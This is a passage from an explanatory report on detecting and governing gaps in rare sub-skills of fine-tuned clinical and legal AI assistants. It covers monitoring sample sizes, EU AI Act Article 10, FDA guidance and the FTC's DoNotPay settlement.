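| Results, with 95% intervals | 84% correct (79% to 88%); serious errors in 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) | Every amount right in 85% of bills (79% to 89%); invented amounts in 1% (0.2% to 5.4%) |
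| Causes ruled out | Wrong answer key, missing information | Text cut from the input, vague prompt |
| Causes still open | Limit of the base model, damage from fine-tuning | Too few examples of unusual wording |
| Restriction | An allergist answers first | A program lists the bill's amounts beside the summary |
| Owner | A named clinician | A named lawyer |

The owner is responsible for the gap until someone closes it, and needs the authority to suspend the part of the service it affects. It helps to agree beforehand what would trigger a suspension, such as two serious errors in a month.

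### Monitoring each sub-skill after release

Real users' questions have no answer key, so specialists have to grade a sample of the answers. A random sample of 200 from the month's 10,000 would include only about four on allergy, so each sub-skill needs its own sample. The allergy sample should also include questions that the software didn't flag as allergy, because any allergy questions it missed will be among them. Complaints can't reliably replace grading, because someone reading a summary that omits a sum of money may not know that the bill contains one.

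Even with separate samples, a decline in a rare sub-skill is slow to detect. Suppose an allergist grades 20 answers a month, and seven or more errors trigger an alarm. At the current error rate of 16%, about 3% of months would produce a false alarm. If the error rate doubled, only 47% of months would trigger the alarm. Checking three months' answers together would raise the chance of detection to about 85%, with a similar risk of a false alarm, but the assistant would give bad advice in the meantime.

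The developer should also track how often users ask about each sub-skill. If allergy questions rose from 2% to 10% of the total in spring, the number of wrong answers about allergy would rise fivefold even if the model didn't change. The developer should rerun the tests whenever the base model, prompt or retrieved documents change, because the old results may no longer apply.

### European rules on data gaps

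Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data that developers use to train and test high-risk AI systems. Developers must assess whether the data sets they need are available, large enough and suitable. They must also identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and ways to address them. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in 2026.

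The article requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete for the system's intended purpose, but it doesn't set a minimum number of examples. An assistant intended for all of medicine therefore needs data on allergy, while one intended only for heart disease may not. Narrowing the intended purpose can reduce both the legal requirements and the risk to patients.

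These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of tool | When it is high-risk | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | EU product law covers it, for example as a medical device, and requires an outside body to assess it | 2 August 2028 |
| Legal | Its purpose is to help courts, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case | 2 December 2027 |

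The requirements for medical devices may still change. The regulation lets the Commission limit Article 10 and several other articles where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

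Most legal tools for law firms probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists judgment-drafting systems as high-risk, but exempts a case-law search engine that summarises published decisions, because that is only a narrow procedural task. A bill summariser isn't among the examples, but it would probably not count as high-risk if lawyers or legislators used it. It would count if it suggested to a judge how a new law applied to a case.

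### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse results in others. Poor results in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients and limit which patients the company can offer it to. The agency regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, so its guidance doesn't cover legal tools.

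The FDA's guidance recommends reporting results by characteristics such as age, sex, disease subtype and severity. This could reveal that a model is weak on a particular disease, but not necessarily that it lacks a skill many diseases require, such as adjusting doses. The FDA also asks companies to describe the size and limitations of their data sets, and suggests that testing at three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It asks companies that start from an existing model to specify the data used to train that model, which developers who fine-tune another company's model can seldom do.

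The guidance is a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October the FDA made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Separate guidance on updates is already final. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company can agree a plan for future changes with the FDA and then make them without a new application each time. A developer might use such a plan to add allergy examples after release.

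Assistants that write free-text answers are harder to fit into this system. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. It considers assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. The law firm Katten describes a process of benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, with monitoring that may extend to the underlying general model.

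The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange would work better for common sub-skills than for rare ones, because a specialty with too few cases to test properly before release will also produce few cases to monitor.

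### The DoNotPay case

In the US, a company that exaggerates what its legal tool can do may break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In its January 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC alleged that none of the service's technologies had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of federal and state law, or on applying that law to facts. It also alleged that employees hadn't tested the quality of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and that the company had never hired lawyers to do so.

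The complaint describes a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT, but doesn't mention fine-tuning. The faults it describes sound like a coverage gap, but more training data wouldn't have fixed them, because even a model that knew the law well couldn't have applied it to facts it never received. The chatbot asked assault victims only for a short phrase about the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to anything they added, and then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

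The FTC's charges concerned DoNotPay's advertising, not its training data. The agency alleged that the company's claims about its service were false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. DoNotPay settled, and the FTC says the final order requires it to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about its chatbot. According to the FTC's case summary, the settlement also requires the company to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and bars it from claiming without evidence that its service can replace a professional one.

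The case therefore doesn't establish a duty to train legal models on a complete body of law. But if a company advertises that its summariser reports every sum of money in a bill, it should have test results for that specific skill. An average score for whole summaries wouldn't support the claim.
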